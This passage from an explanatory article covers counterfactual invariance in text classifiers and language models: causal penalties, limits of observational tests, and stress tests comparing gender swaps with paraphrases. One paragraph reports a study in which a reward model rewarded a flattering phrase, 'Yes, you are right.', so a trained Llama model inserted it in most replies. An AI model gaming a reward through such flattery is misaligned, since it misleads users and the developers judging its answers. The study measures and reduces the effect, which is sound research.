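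Here the label causes the text, so the conditional penalty is correct. A developer who used the marginal penalty with a large λ would push training away from the perfect classifier and toward the one that equalizes predictions across cuisines. That classifier has to treat the cuisines differently to make its 36 errors. The constant classifier in the last row incurs neither penalty and also satisfies the definition of invariance.

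A simpler penalty that compares only the average outputs of the two groups can miss a dependence on cuisine. Suppose a classifier gives every Mexican review a probability of 0.5, and gives half the Indian reviews 0.1 and half 0.9. Both groups average 0.5, although the output depends on the cuisine. A Gaussian kernel detects the difference. *When Covariance Is Not Enough* (2026) demonstrates the same problem in a simulation of gene activity in single cells. When tissue type changed only the variability of some genes, a covariance penalty failed at every strength, and adding a kernel penalty fixed this.

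### What happened in the 2021 experiments

Veitch and colleagues tested both penalties on BERT, an early language model that developers often adapted into classifiers. The experiments are old for this field, but they compare the correct and incorrect penalties directly.

One test used an artificial attribute, so that the exact counterfactual texts were available. The researchers took the first 20 tokens of Amazon clothing reviews and randomly assigned each review one of two suffixes, which they added to very common words, so that "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They selected reviews so that the suffix and the star rating (high or low) were correlated, which left 13,315 reviews for training. Swapping the suffixes produced the counterfactual version of a review. The label causes the text here, and the conditional penalty reduced the share of predicted labels that changed after the swap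 to 1.4%, compared with 2.8% at best for the marginal penalty. Strong marginal penalties also came with very low accuracy, as the algebra for the restaurant reviews would suggest.

The next tests used sentiment as the attribute, approximated by star rating. The researchers used helpfulness votes as a label that the text causes, and whether the product had the tag "Clothing" as a label that causes the text. They made each label correlate with sentiment in the training data, then edited test reviews by swapping positive adjectives for negative ones and vice versa. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal graph reduced how much the swaps changed the predicted probabilities. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made the classifier *more* sensitive to the swaps than it was with no penalty. Adjective swaps only approximate the counterfactual texts, so these results are weaker evidence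 about invariance than the suffix test.

The last dataset was MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Annotators received a label and wrote a sentence to fit it, so the label causes the text. They often wrote contradictions with words such as "not". Veitch and colleagues divided the pairs into six groups by label and by whether a negation word was present, and measured accuracy on the worst group. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on this group but slightly reduced overall accuracy. The marginal penalty did not improve accuracy on the worst group. With too much weight on the penalty, the classifier gave every pair the same label, and its accuracy on the worst group fell to zero.

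MNLI is an awkward case for invariance, though, because "not" often changes the correct answer. Accuracy improved on examples where negation is misleading, but a classifier can get better at these without becoming invariant to negation.

### When invariance helps on new data

Invariance might also help a classifier keep its accuracy when a correlation changes, as in the city where the strict restaurant critics visit Indian restaurants. Veitch and colleagues prove a result of this kind for pairs of datasets they call *causally compatible*, which follow the same causal graph and have the same overall distribution of labels. The two datasets may differ in how common each value of the confounder is, or in the rule that selects the texts.

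The theorem concerns the predictor with the lowest average loss among all the invariant ones, where the loss is squared error or cross-entropy (the usual training loss for classifiers). Under certain conditions, the best invariant predictor on the training data is also the best invariant predictor on any causally compatible dataset. The conditions depend on the graph:

- If the label causes the text, the theorem needs nothing further.
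- If the text causes the label and selection produces the association, the association must be purely spurious.
- If the text causes the label and confounding produces the association, it must be purely spurious and the effects must also add up: Y = g(attribute-free part) + h(confounder) + noise.

When the label causes the text, the best invariant predictor is the same in both datasets. It gives the probability of each label given the attribute-free part of the text. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends only on how common each label is and how often each label produces such a text. Causal compatibility holds the label frequencies fixed, and neither the confounder nor the selection rule affects how writers express a given verdict. If the critics in the new city were harsher, so that fewer reviews were positive, the theorem would not apply.

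The additive condition excludes interactions with the confounder. Suppose long reviews are more helpful for electronics and short ones are more helpful for books. A classifier trained mostly on electronics would learn to favor long reviews and would make mistakes on a site that sells mostly books, even though sentiment plays no part in those mistakes.

Veitch and colleagues tested the prediction on the Amazon reviews by training classifiers at one strength of correlation and testing them at others. Without a penalty, the classifiers' accuracy fell steeply as the correlation reversed. When predicting helpfulness, classifiers trained on data where label and sentiment agreed 30% of the time did worse than chance on data where the two agreed 80% of the time. Classifiers trained with the matching penalty no longer used the correlation, so they lost less accuracy when it changed but were somewhat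 less accurate on data like the training set.

The best invariant predictor is not necessarily the best predictor. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under the theorem's conditions, it has the lowest worst-case loss across all causally compatible datasets if the shared part of the text also carries no extra information about the label and every value of the attribute that occurs with one label also occurs with another.

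It can fail when the shared part is informative. In the counterexample, the whole text is a single bit X that equals 1 exactly when Y and Z are both 1. For example, consider a classifier whose only input is whether a review contains the phrase "best tacos in town", which writers use exactly when the food is Mexican and they liked it. For a satisfied customer, changing the cuisine removes the phrase, so an invariant classifier must give the same output with and without it. It can do no better than report the overall share of positive reviews. Yet reviews containing the phrase are always positive in every causally compatible dataset. A classifier that reports certainty when it finds the phrase, and the overall share otherwise, is never worse and is better whenever the phrase occurs. Invariance to cuisine therefore makes the predictions worse here, and a larger dataset would not fix that.

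Anthis and Veitch identify circumstances in which requiring counterfactual fairness does not reduce accuracy. If selection alone produced the association between group and label, the best counterfactually fair predictor on the biased data is also the best of all predictors on data without selection. When the selection depends on the label, this also requires the two datasets to have the same share of each label. No comparably simple condition covers wrong labels, such as those that result when crimes go unreported.

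### Later penalties, and methods that try to infer the graph

The conditional penalty compares groups of texts that share a label. This works when the labels are two categories of star rating, but not for an attribute such as length or a label such as price. Training uses small batches, and a batch may contain no two texts with the same price.

Quinzan and colleagues use a kernel measure called the Hilbert-Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC), which handles continuous variables. They report that it performs about as well as the earlier penalties in the two settings those penalties cover. They also found that forcing the measure to zero usually ruins the predictor. They advise training without the penalty first, deciding how much accuracy one is willing to lose, and then using the largest penalty weight that stays within that limit.

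HSCIC requires new regressions for every batch because the classifier's features keep changing. *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning* (Pogodin, Deka and colleagues, 2022) avoids this with a measure called CIRCE. Before training, the method fits one regression on held-out data to predict functions of the attribute from the label, then subtracts the prediction to leave the variation in the attribute that the label does not explain. The penalty measures how strongly the classifier's features vary with this remainder at each level of the label. With a sufficiently rich kernel, CIRCE is zero exactly when the features are independent of the attribute given the label.

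*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later applied the MMD penalties to reward models, which score a language model's answers so that developers can train it to give higher-scoring ones. The researchers built a dataset in which the phrase "Yes, you are right." appeared in the preferred answer 80% of the time and in the rejected answer otherwise. They trained reward models on it, used those to train an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and sampled 50 replies to each test question. With an ordinary reward model, all 50 replies contained the phrase for 92.67% of the questions. The marginal penalty reduced this to 62.64% and the conditional penalty to 19.78%.

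Wang and colleagues derive the marginal penalty from a graph in which the text causes the preference. But in this dataset, they inserted the phrase after fixing which answer was preferred. The rest of the answer predicts the preference, and the preference predicts the phrase, so the score from a reward model that ignored the phrase would be independent of the phrase only conditional on the preference. The theory therefore predicts the conditional penalty's better result when the graph matches how the data were generated.

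Their results on film reviews that mention acting are more mixed. The conditional penalty reduced a measure of bias from 20.9 to 7.7 but lowered accuracy from 71.8% to 60.6%. The marginal penalty left more bias (13.2) but raised accuracy to 86.2%. A later method in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) produced average rewards that barely changed with answer length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length groups. Equal averages are weaker evidence than equal distributions, as the single-cell simulation illustrates.

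All of these penalties require someone to choose an independence in advance. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to infer it from data collected in several environments, such as different hospitals. Their method, SaCRL, considers three candidates, where E is the environment and φ(X) stands for the features the model computes from its input:

- φ(X) ⊥ E | Y
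- φ(X) ⊥ E
- Y ⊥ E | φ(X), the condition behind invariant risk minimization

During training, SaCRL measures how badly the features violate each candidate independence and gives the most weight to the one with the smallest violation. The reasoning is that a model can satisfy the correct independence and still predict well, but must discard useful information to satisfy an incorrect one. With 5,000 simulated examples, the method chose the correct candidate at least 95% of the time. On data from published causal networks, it did so in 75% to 95% of runs.

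The evidence that this improves predictions is weaker. In one test, models had to classify handwritten digits as low or high when the digits' color was misleading. SaCRL got 45.2% right, ordinary training 27.2%, and CIRCE 10.3%, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Behnam and Wang also chose the penalty weight using accuracy in the test environment, which a developer could not do before deployment. On a set of photographs and drawings, none of the three independences held exactly. Support for the third candidate is also weak. According to *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), there is limited evidence that invariant risk minimization outperforms ordinary training.

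SaCRL still needs causal assumptions. Behnam and Wang assume the data follow one of three graphs, and they found the choice among them unstable with only two environments. They tested the method on simulated data and images, not on text. SaCRL also replaces the attribute with the environment, and Veitch and colleagues warn that these have different causal meanings. A developer may want a classifier to ignore a review's sentiment but not everything that differs between websites.

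## Can observational data show that a text model is counterfactually invariant?

Observational data cannot show that a text model is counterfactually invariant unless the model's output never varies. Even on unlimited data, a classifier can exactly satisfy the independence condition that invariance implies and still change its output for every writer when the attribute changes. This is possible because the data contain each text under only one value of the attribute, so they are compatible with very different sets of counterfactual texts.

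### A case with four kinds of writer

Fawkes and Evans prove this using an example with one yes-or-no attribute and one yes-or-no output. In a text version of their example, a coin toss sends each diner to a Mexican or an Indian restaurant, everyone enjoys the meal, and a classifier labels a review positive if it contains an exclamation mark. The coin toss rules out confounding, and because everyone enjoys the meal, conditioning on enjoyment makes no difference. The signature therefore only requires the classifier to label the same share of Mexican and Indian reviews positive.

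Once we fix everything else about a writer and an evening, the output depends only on the cuisine, and it can do so in just four ways. The writer uses an exclamation mark never, always, only about Indian food or only about Mexican food. Every causal model of the situation amounts to a list of how common these four kinds of writer are. If half the reviews of each cuisine contain an exclamation mark, all three of these populations fit the data:

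| Kind of writer | Label if Mexican | Label if Indian | Population A | Population B | Population C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the mark | negative | negative | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Always uses it | positive | positive | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| Only about Indian food | negative | positive | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Only about Mexican food | positive | negative | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Writers whose label stays the same | | | 100% | 50% | 0% |

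The classifier is identical in all three columns. It is invariant in population A, but in population C invariance fails for everyone, as in the exclusive-or pattern. More reviews would only make the estimates of the 50% figures more precise.

For other figures, let p_M be the share of Mexican reviews that the classifier labels negative, p_I the same share for Indian reviews, and λ the share of writers who never use an exclamation mark. The data then fix the other shares in terms of λ:

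- only about Indian food: p_M − λ
- only about Mexican food: p_I − λ
- always: 1 − p_M − p_I + λ

The writers whose label stays the same are those who never use the mark and those who always do, so

agreement = 1 − p_M − p_I + 2λ.

The data don't determine λ. It can take any value that leaves no share negative, from the larger of 0 and p_M + p_I − 1 up to the smaller of p_M and p_I. When p_M and p_I are both 0.5, λ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and agreement anywhere from 0% to 100%.

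When both shares are 0.9, λ can range from 0.8 to 0.9 and agreement from 80% to 100%. The 80% minimum comes from the skewed outputs, not from independence. If only 10% of reviews get a positive label under either cuisine, at most 10% of writers can switch from positive to negative and at most 10% the other way, so agreement is again at least 80%. The minimum can also be high when independence fails. With shares of 0.9 and 0.85, agreement lies between 75% and 95%. A comment filter that removes 1% of the comments from each of two groups would make the same decision under either group for at least 98% of writers, even if every removal depended on the writer's group.

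### What a failed test establishes

The formula also gives an upper limit on agreement, which is 1 minus the difference between p_M and p_I. If the classifier labels 60% of the Mexican reviews positive and 50% of the Indian ones, the label would change for at least 10% of writers and possibly for as many as 90%.

A failed test therefore shows that a model is not counterfactually invariant, provided that the causal graph is right and the difference is too large to be chance. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, recommend using demographic parity this way, as a simple check that can show a predictor is counterfactually unfair. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) shows that, in its model of university admissions, a valid test of parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness if there is no confounding.

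If a test is based on the wrong causal graph, a model can fail it and still be counterfactually invariant. For example, the restaurant classifier that always identifies the writer's verdict would fail a test that didn't take those verdicts into account. A failure can also show that the causal model is wrong. Kusner and colleagues consider a predictor that uses only a person's background factor, which they compute by assuming that an observed fact equals a multiple of the protected attribute plus that factor. If this equation is correct, the predictor must satisfy demographic parity, so a failed parity test would show that the equation is wrong.

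### Why more independence tests do not help

Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independences bounds how often a yes-or-no output agrees across two values of the attribute, even if the tester records more variables, such as the writer's age or the length of the review. To prove this, they place the two-variable example inside a larger model and generate every other variable independently. All the extra tests then pass, and agreement can still be anything from 0% to 100%.

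They also prove that, among discrete models that satisfy the required independences, almost none are invariant, meaning that the invariant ones form a set of zero volume. In the example with 50% shares, every λ between 0 and 0.5 gives a model that fits the data, but only λ = 0.5 gives invariance. A single point on a line has no length, so a λ drawn from a smooth distribution would equal 0.5 with probability zero. The general proof uses the fact that the probability of agreement is a polynomial in the model's parameters, or a ratio of polynomials. If such a function differs from 1 anywhere, it equals 1 only on a set of zero volume.

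Fawkes and Evans also show that in almost all discrete causal models, the only invariant functions are those of variables that the attribute does not affect. To prove this, they take any function that uses an affected variable and construct one model in which changing the attribute switches that variable between two values that give different outputs. By the polynomial argument, one such failure means that the function fails in almost all models. If the attribute affects every variable, only constant functions remain. This is a difficulty for counterfactual fairness, since many researchers believe that race or gender affects nearly every recorded fact about a person.

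A claim about "almost all" models may not apply to real text. A smooth probability distribution over models gives some probability to every conceivable response to the attribute, even that of a writer who would praise a Mexican meal but copy out a train timetable after an Indian one. Real writers have habits, and software follows rules, so many responses never occur. Veitch and colleagues built a suffix test whose arrangement has measure zero among all possible ones. In that test, the attribute affects the words the classifier receives, but a classifier that stripped the artificial suffixes would be invariant without being constant.

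The result also depends on how an analyst divides the text. If the analyst treats a whole review as one variable, the cuisine affects that variable, and under almost every causal model only constant classifiers are invariant. If the analyst separates the words about food from the remaining words, and the cuisine affects only the food words, a classifier can use the rest. The theorem therefore allows useful invariant text classifiers, but finding one requires knowing how the attribute affects the text.

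### Why experiments do not settle it either

The gap in the restaurant example is an instance of the causal hierarchy theorem. It differs from the familiar gap between correlation and causation because the coin toss already made the example a randomized experiment. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves the theorem for Pearl's three levels of causal question. For almost every structural causal model, complete data at one level are not enough to answer some questions at the next. "Almost every" again means that a model drawn from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

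One of their examples concerns a patient who took a treatment and died. In one model, the treatment has no effect on anyone, so this patient would have died anyway. In another, half of patients survive only with the treatment and the other half only without it, so this patient would have lived without it. Both models predict 50% survival with and without treatment, in both hospital records and a randomized trial.

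De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, separates what experiments can establish from the choice of how to pair outcomes across treatments. In a fictitious trial, Alice takes dose 4 and has a health score of 5. Dose 6 would have given her a score of about 6.9 if patients keep their rank when the dose changes, or about 12.6 if the ranks reverse. Both pairings give the same distribution of scores at each dose, and De Lara calls the choice between them arbitrary and unfalsifiable.

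Bareinboim and colleagues stress that causal inference can still succeed, despite their theorem, when an analyst adds assumptions. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) mentions one called monotonicity. In the restaurant example, it could mean that nobody uses an exclamation mark only about Mexican food. Suppose the classifier also passes the independence test, with equal shares of positive labels for the two cuisines. Then nobody uses an exclamation mark only about Indian food either, so the classifier must be invariant. But people's tastes differ, and counting exclamation marks could not show that the assumption holds. Ibeling and Icard prove more generally, in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), that assumptions strong enough to license causal conclusions cannot themselves be verified statistically.

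### Is the signature still a useful proxy?

Besides the gap between individuals and distributions, Veitch and colleagues give two reasons why a classifier can satisfy a signature without being invariant. First, the data may lack some values of the attribute. If they include no Thai food, for example, a classifier could treat Mexican and Indian food alike and still mark down Thai food. Second, the graph may omit a common cause of the attribute and the text. If reserved people preferred Mexican restaurants and Mexican food made people more exuberant, the two effects could cancel in the data. Veitch and colleagues regard this as a basic limit of observational data, but say that the signature is in some sense the closest available proxy for invariance and that enforcing it works well in practice.

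The suffix test gives some support to the practical claim. After training with the matching penalty, swapping the suffix changed fewer of the classifier's labels, only 1.4%. This is probably because a classifier can satisfy the penalty by ignoring the suffix, whereas opposite reactions to the suffix would have to cancel exactly across many reviews. But the researchers could measure the 1.4% only because they could swap the suffixes and run the classifier again. The result therefore supports training with the penalty, but not treating a low penalty as evidence of invariance when the counterfactual texts are unavailable.

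There is also an argument for treating independence as evidence of invariance. Researchers who infer causal graphs from data often assume *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence they find reflects missing arrows in the graph rather than effects that happen to cancel. They usually justify this by arguing that exact cancellation has measure zero. By this reasoning, if the exclamation marks are equally common for both cuisines, the cuisine probably has no effect on them. Fawkes and Evans compare their own measure-zero result to this one, but they advise against treating independence as evidence of invariance. The two results are compatible because the first covers all models in which the attribute has an effect, where cancellation is rare, while theirs covers only models that already satisfy the independence, where invariance is rare.

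Faithfulness is a reasonable assumption about exclamation marks that nobody has manipulated. It is much weaker for a classifier trained to satisfy the independence, because training may have produced a cancellation. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024) shows that such a case is easy to construct. If two groups have normally distributed scores and a predictor reports how many standard deviations each person is above their own group's average, its output has the same distribution in both groups. Whether it is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores a person would have in each group. Someone with an output of 2 would also get 2 in the other group if ρ = 1, 0 on average if ρ = 0, and −2 if ρ = −1. We cannot determine ρ from observational or experimental data.

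Silva responds to Rosenblatt and Witter, who argue that demographic parity and counterfactual fairness are "basically" equivalent. To get from parity to fairness, they take the output of a predictor that satisfies parity and declare it to be the person's background factor. A prediction based on that factor is then counterfactually fair, because by definition the protected attribute does not affect background factors. Silva objects that giving a computed number this name does not make it a real cause that stays fixed when the attribute changes. Rosenblatt and Witter say they assume no causal model is given and build one of their choice. Their theorem therefore shows that the predictor is fair under some causal model, but a tester needs to know whether it is fair under the actual one. In the restaurant example, anyone can likewise choose population A and declare the exclamation-mark classifier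 invariant.

### Uninformative words

A different proposal tests the words in a dataset instead of a model's outputs. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, argue that in language-understanding tasks no single word should carry information about the label. "Amazing" appears mostly in favorable film reviews, but a competent reader still checks for negation and sarcasm. To find words that violate the requirement, they compute

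z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n),

where n is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share one would expect if the word were uninformative. Suppose 55% of the reviews that contain some word are positive, and p₀ is 50%. With 100 occurrences z is 1, which chance easily explains, and with 10,000 it is 10. A larger dataset from the same source therefore exposes more such words.

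Gardner and colleagues applied the test to SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs with three possible labels, and found a very large number of informative words, even after a strict correction for testing 28,000 words. When they then gave a trained model single words as input, the probability it assigned to the label associated with each word was 7.9 to 14.7 percentage points higher for words with high z than for words with low z, depending on the label.

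Whether a word is informative does not determine whether a model should ignore it. "Pizza" and "sushi" are informative in Eisenstein's toy model, although swapping them leaves the correct label unchanged. "Not" can reverse the label, but it is uninformative whenever it is equally common in favorable sentences and complaints, say in 10% of each. For the adjective to be uninformative as well, exactly half the sentences of each kind would have to contain a negation. A richer grammar adds more conditions, so in realistic text nearly every word will be informative. Gardner's test can produce a list of suspect words, but someone who understands the task has to decide which of them matter.

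### What is missing is the text

A text classifier is easier to study than a patient in a drug trial because a tester can run it on any text. In the restaurant example, we know the classifier's output for every possible review, but we still can't distinguish population A from population C because we don't know what each writer would have written about the other cuisine. If we had that second review, we could run the classifier on it and see whether the prediction changes for that writer.

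Experiments can sometimes supply counterfactual data directly. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, study which counterfactual distributions an experimenter can physically sample from, and their *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (2026) extends the theory of causal identification to use such samples. For reviews, an experimenter might send the same person to both restaurants, but the two reviews could also differ because the second visit happens on another evening and the writer can compare the meal with the first one.

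Testers therefore have to get the second text from somewhere else, and each source requires an assumption that the original reviews cannot confirm:

| Source of the second text | How it works | What one must assume |
|---|---|---|
| A causal model | Infers the writer's background factors, then solves the equations with the new attribute | The equations are right, including how they pair actual and counterfactual texts |
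| A human editor | Rewrites the review for the other cuisine | The editor changes everything the cuisine would have changed, and nothing else |
| A generator, such as a language model | Produces a new version from the original and an instruction | The new version is what the original writer would have produced |
| A fixed swap rule | Exchanges listed words | The attribute affects only those words, and each replacement fits its context |

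For numerical data, counterfactuals can be identified under certain assumptions. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) considers models in which each value of the noise gives a different outcome. When the outcome is a single number, counterfactuals are identified, under some technical conditions, if the outcome always rises or always falls with the noise and there is an *instrumental variable*, which is independent of the noise and influences the outcome only through the outcome's direct causes. The paper extends this result to outcomes with several numbers. Reviews have no natural order from low to high, so it is hard to say what the corresponding condition would mean for them, let alone whether it holds.

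Training a generator on more text does not solve the problem, because ordinary collections of reviews do not pair a writer's actual review with its counterfactual. The generator has to get its way of pairing them from its design, its instructions or examples of rewriting. Demir and colleagues construct the pairs themselves, with a dataset of controlled prompts for language models. A swap rule is sure to give the exact counterfactual text only when a program inserted the attribute, as in the suffix test.

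## What does a changed prediction on an edited text show?

If a model's prediction changes when someone edits an attribute in a text, the model is not invariant to that edit. The change does not show that the model is especially sensitive to the attribute, because models often change their predictions after a rewording too. To attribute the change to the edited attribute, a tester has to compare the prediction changes that follow such edits with those that follow rewording.

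### Invariance tests and directional tests

Checking predictions on edited inputs is called stress testing. Much of the current practice goes back to *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020), which introduced CheckList, a method and software tool adapted from software engineering.

In a CheckList *invariance test*, the tester makes an edit that should not affect the answer, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline, and records a failure if the predicted sentiment changes. In a *directional test*, the edit should move the output in a known direction or not at all. For example, adding "You are lame." to the tweet should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. Neither test needs labeled data, because each compares two outputs of the same model.

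A classifier that always predicts the same label passes both tests, so CheckList also includes *minimum functionality tests*, which are simple sentences with known labels, such as "I despised that aircraft."

Testers can edit real texts or generate new ones from templates. A template is a sentence with gaps, each filled from a word list. With 3 negations, 10 verbs and 20 nouns, the template "I (negation) (verb) the (noun)" produces 600 sentences. CheckList also uses a language model to suggest fillers, which the tester then sorts.

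Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in 2019. Swapping place names produced failures on 20.8% of tweets for Google's service and 14.8% for Amazon's. Adding a random web link or username made Amazon's service fail more often, on 24.8% of tweets, so its place-name failures may not show a bias about places. Those models are out of date, but *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) adapts the same kinds of edit to large language models.

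### Counting flips

The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the two texts get different predicted labels. If a tester swaps the cuisine in 200 reviews and 18 predicted labels change, the flip rate is 9%. CheckList's failure rate counts a change only if the probability also moves by more than 0.1. If a review's predicted probability of being positive goes from 0.52 to 0.48, that is a flip but not a CheckList failure.

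A language model that samples its answers may also change them when the prompt stays the same, so testers rerun unchanged prompts to measure this noise. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) had five language models rate the urgency of emergency patients from written descriptions, then swapped each patient's gender and first name. After excluding 22 cases in which the condition depended on sex, they had 9,346 pairs. Flip rates ranged from 9.9% for GPT-4.1-Nano to 43.8% for Nemotron-3-Super, compared with a noise level of about 0.4%.

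Young and Matthews also compared how often the female and male versions of a patient got the less urgent rating, because flip rates don't show which group the changes disadvantage. Nemotron had the highest flip rate, but its female-to-male ratio was close to even, at 0.92 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.1 flipped less often, yet it gave the female version the less urgent rating 2.15 times as often as the male version.

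### One attribute, many edits

A tester can change a patient's gender in a text by replacing "male" with "female", changing the pronouns or changing the name, and each edit changes different words. Young and Matthews separated two of these edits. For Gemini-3-Flash, swapping the gender word alone left the ratio at 1.00, while swapping the name as well raised it to 1.34. For DeepSeek, swapping the gender word alone gave 1.57. The measured effect of gender on Gemini therefore depends on which edit the tester chose.

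Epidemiologists call the assumption that fails here *treatment variation irrelevance*, meaning that every version of a treatment would have the same effect on a given individual. Schwartz, Gatto and Campbell (2012), in *Extending the sufficient component cause model*, illustrate it with a trial that assigns people to cycle 30 miles a week and records who loses weight. Some routes are flat and some are hilly. If one person would lose weight only on flat routes and another only on hilly ones, cycling has no single effect on either person, and the trial's average depends on how many people happened to ride each route.

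One remedy is to define the treatment more narrowly, as "cycling on hills" or "replacing 'male' with 'female' in this sentence". The effect is then well defined, but we learn less from it about cycling or gender in general. Schwartz and colleagues also point out this tension.

In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to language models. Every edit to an attribute also changes the wording, so a nonzero flip rate could come from either change. They call this the attribution problem. To solve it, they measure how much the model reacts to a change of wording alone.

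### The paraphrase baseline

The paraphrase works somewhat like a placebo in a drug trial. For each original text, Yang and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Make the targeted edit, such as a gender swap, and record the share of tokens it changes.
2. Have a language model paraphrase the original, keeping its meaning and changing about the same share of tokens.
3. Run the tested model on all three texts and measure how far each edit moves its answer probabilities from those for the original.
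4. Test whether the targeted edit moves them further, on average, than the paraphrase does.

In one case, the gender swap changed 1 of 58 tokens, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly" in the description of an intense ache. The two edits should be the same size because larger edits flip more predictions. On one medical question, the flip rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rose from 6% to 14% as the share of tokens changed by the paraphrases rose from 5% to 60%.

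Step 3 could use the flip rate, but that discards most of the information in the probabilities. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 on the original text and 0.85 on the edited one. The probability of "no" has tripled, but the flip rate does not count this as a change because the model's answer is still "yes".

The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* (JSD) does register the shift. Let P and Q be the model's probabilities for the two texts, and let M be their average. Then

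JSD = ½ Σ P(k) log₂(P(k)/M(k)) + ½ Σ Q(k) log₂(Q(k)/M(k)),

where the sums run over the possible answers k. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no answer in common. In the example, P is (0.95, 0.05), Q is (0.85, 0.15) and M is (0.90, 0.10). The two sums come to about 0.024 and 0.018, so the JSD is 0.021. Another pair that crosses the 50% line shows how far the measures can disagree:

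| Probability of "yes" | Flip | JSD | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 → 0.85 | no | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| 0.52 → 0.48 | yes | 0.001 | −0.16 |

The log-odds in the last column are the natural logarithm of the probability of "yes" divided by the probability of "no".

For step 4, Yang and colleagues subtract the paraphrase's JSD from the targeted edit's JSD for each text, then apply a paired t-test, which compares the average difference with its standard error. Pairing helps because any edit to some borderline texts changes the model's prediction a lot, and the subtraction removes much of that variation.

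JSD has no sign, so it can't show whether the edits favor one group. For that, Yang and colleagues use a regression:

log-odds after the swap − log-odds after the paraphrase = β × d + error,

where d is +1 if the swap made the person female and −1 if it made the person male. Suppose swaps to female always lower the log-odds by 0.5 and swaps to male always raise them by 0.5. Then β is −0.5. If the swaps instead moved the log-odds by 0.5 in random directions, the average JSD could be just as large, but β would be near zero. The estimate is an average over the wordings tried, and estimating such average concept effects raises further problems of its own.

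### Which effects survive the comparison

Yang and colleagues first tested 919 diagnosis questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, selecting ones for which the patient's gender should not matter. An 8-billion-parameter model changed its answer on 14.9% of them after a gender swap and on 14.1% after a matched paraphrase, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter model changed its answer less often, on 7.4% after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase, but this difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04). Gender therefore had some effect on the larger model beyond that of rewording, though a much smaller one than the 7.4% alone would suggest.

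Yang and colleagues then re-examined MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions on which earlier researchers had reported that gender and writing style influence language models more than they influence human experts. Two Llama models answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient, such as whether the patient could manage at home. Yang and colleagues ran 120 tests against the paraphrase baseline, one for each combination of four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. After a correction for multiple testing, five were significant, all for the smaller model on "colorful" edits, which added exclamations and words like "really". None of the gender edits had a significant effect.

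The paraphrases were a better control for the gender edits than for the colorful rewrites. They matched the length of the gender edits in 196 of 200 cases. The colorful rewrites often changed more than half the tokens, and many of their paraphrases changed fewer, which exaggerates the apparent effect of the style. With only 100 patients, though, small gender effects could have gone undetected.

Rerunning unchanged prompts would not have been an adequate substitute for paraphrasing. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the edit changed the answers by more than sampling noise, but in 12 of those 14 the change was not significant when compared with the paraphrases. The two tests use different statistics, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole drop. Still, the low noise in the emergency-room study does not establish that its flips were due to gender. The lopsided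 ratio for DeepSeek is better evidence, since a general sensitivity to wording should hurt men and women about equally often.

A clear gender effect remained when Qwen3 models decided whether a short biography described a professor or a nurse. Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words in 4,472 biographies. For the 32-billion-parameter model, β was about −0.49, so making the person female cut the odds of "professor" by roughly 39%. The flip rate exceeded the paraphrase baseline by only 0.7 percentage points. The model's log-odds were typically far from zero (standard deviation about 15 to 20), so a shift of half a unit rarely changed the answer.

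*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that answer surveys in the role of a described person, shows how the choice of measure can hide how small a shift is. One common effect size divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary between respondents, so a model that shifts every respondent's answer by the same tiny amount gets a very large value. The shift is real but small compared with the spread of real people's answers, so the audit also measures it against that spread.

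The biographies also give reason for caution about another null result. DiscrimEval is a set of 70 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. Changing the person from white to Black raised the 70-billion-parameter Llama model's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of 14 changes of gender, race or age had an effect significantly different from that of paraphrasing. The tests compared only the size of the shifts in log-odds, so they would barely distinguish a race swap that always raises the log-odds by one from a paraphrase that raises or lowers them by one at random, although only the swap favors a group.

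### Refuting invariance and blaming the attribute

The MedQA result does not show that the smaller model is invariant to the patient's gender. If gender is irrelevant to the diagnosis, both versions of a question have the same correct answer. A deterministic model that answers them differently is therefore not invariant on that pair, however it reacts to paraphrases. The smaller model's 14.1% flip rate on paraphrases is an additional fault. A model that samples its answers violates invariance only if its answer distributions differ between the two versions.

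The baseline is necessary for a different claim, that gender affects the model more than other rewordings do. That claim matters for repairing the model, because if any rewording causes as many flips, training aimed only at gender would probably leave most of the problem in place. *Belief-Sim* (2026), which swaps demographic details in prompts about misinformation, likewise warns that flips don't specifically measure stereotyping.

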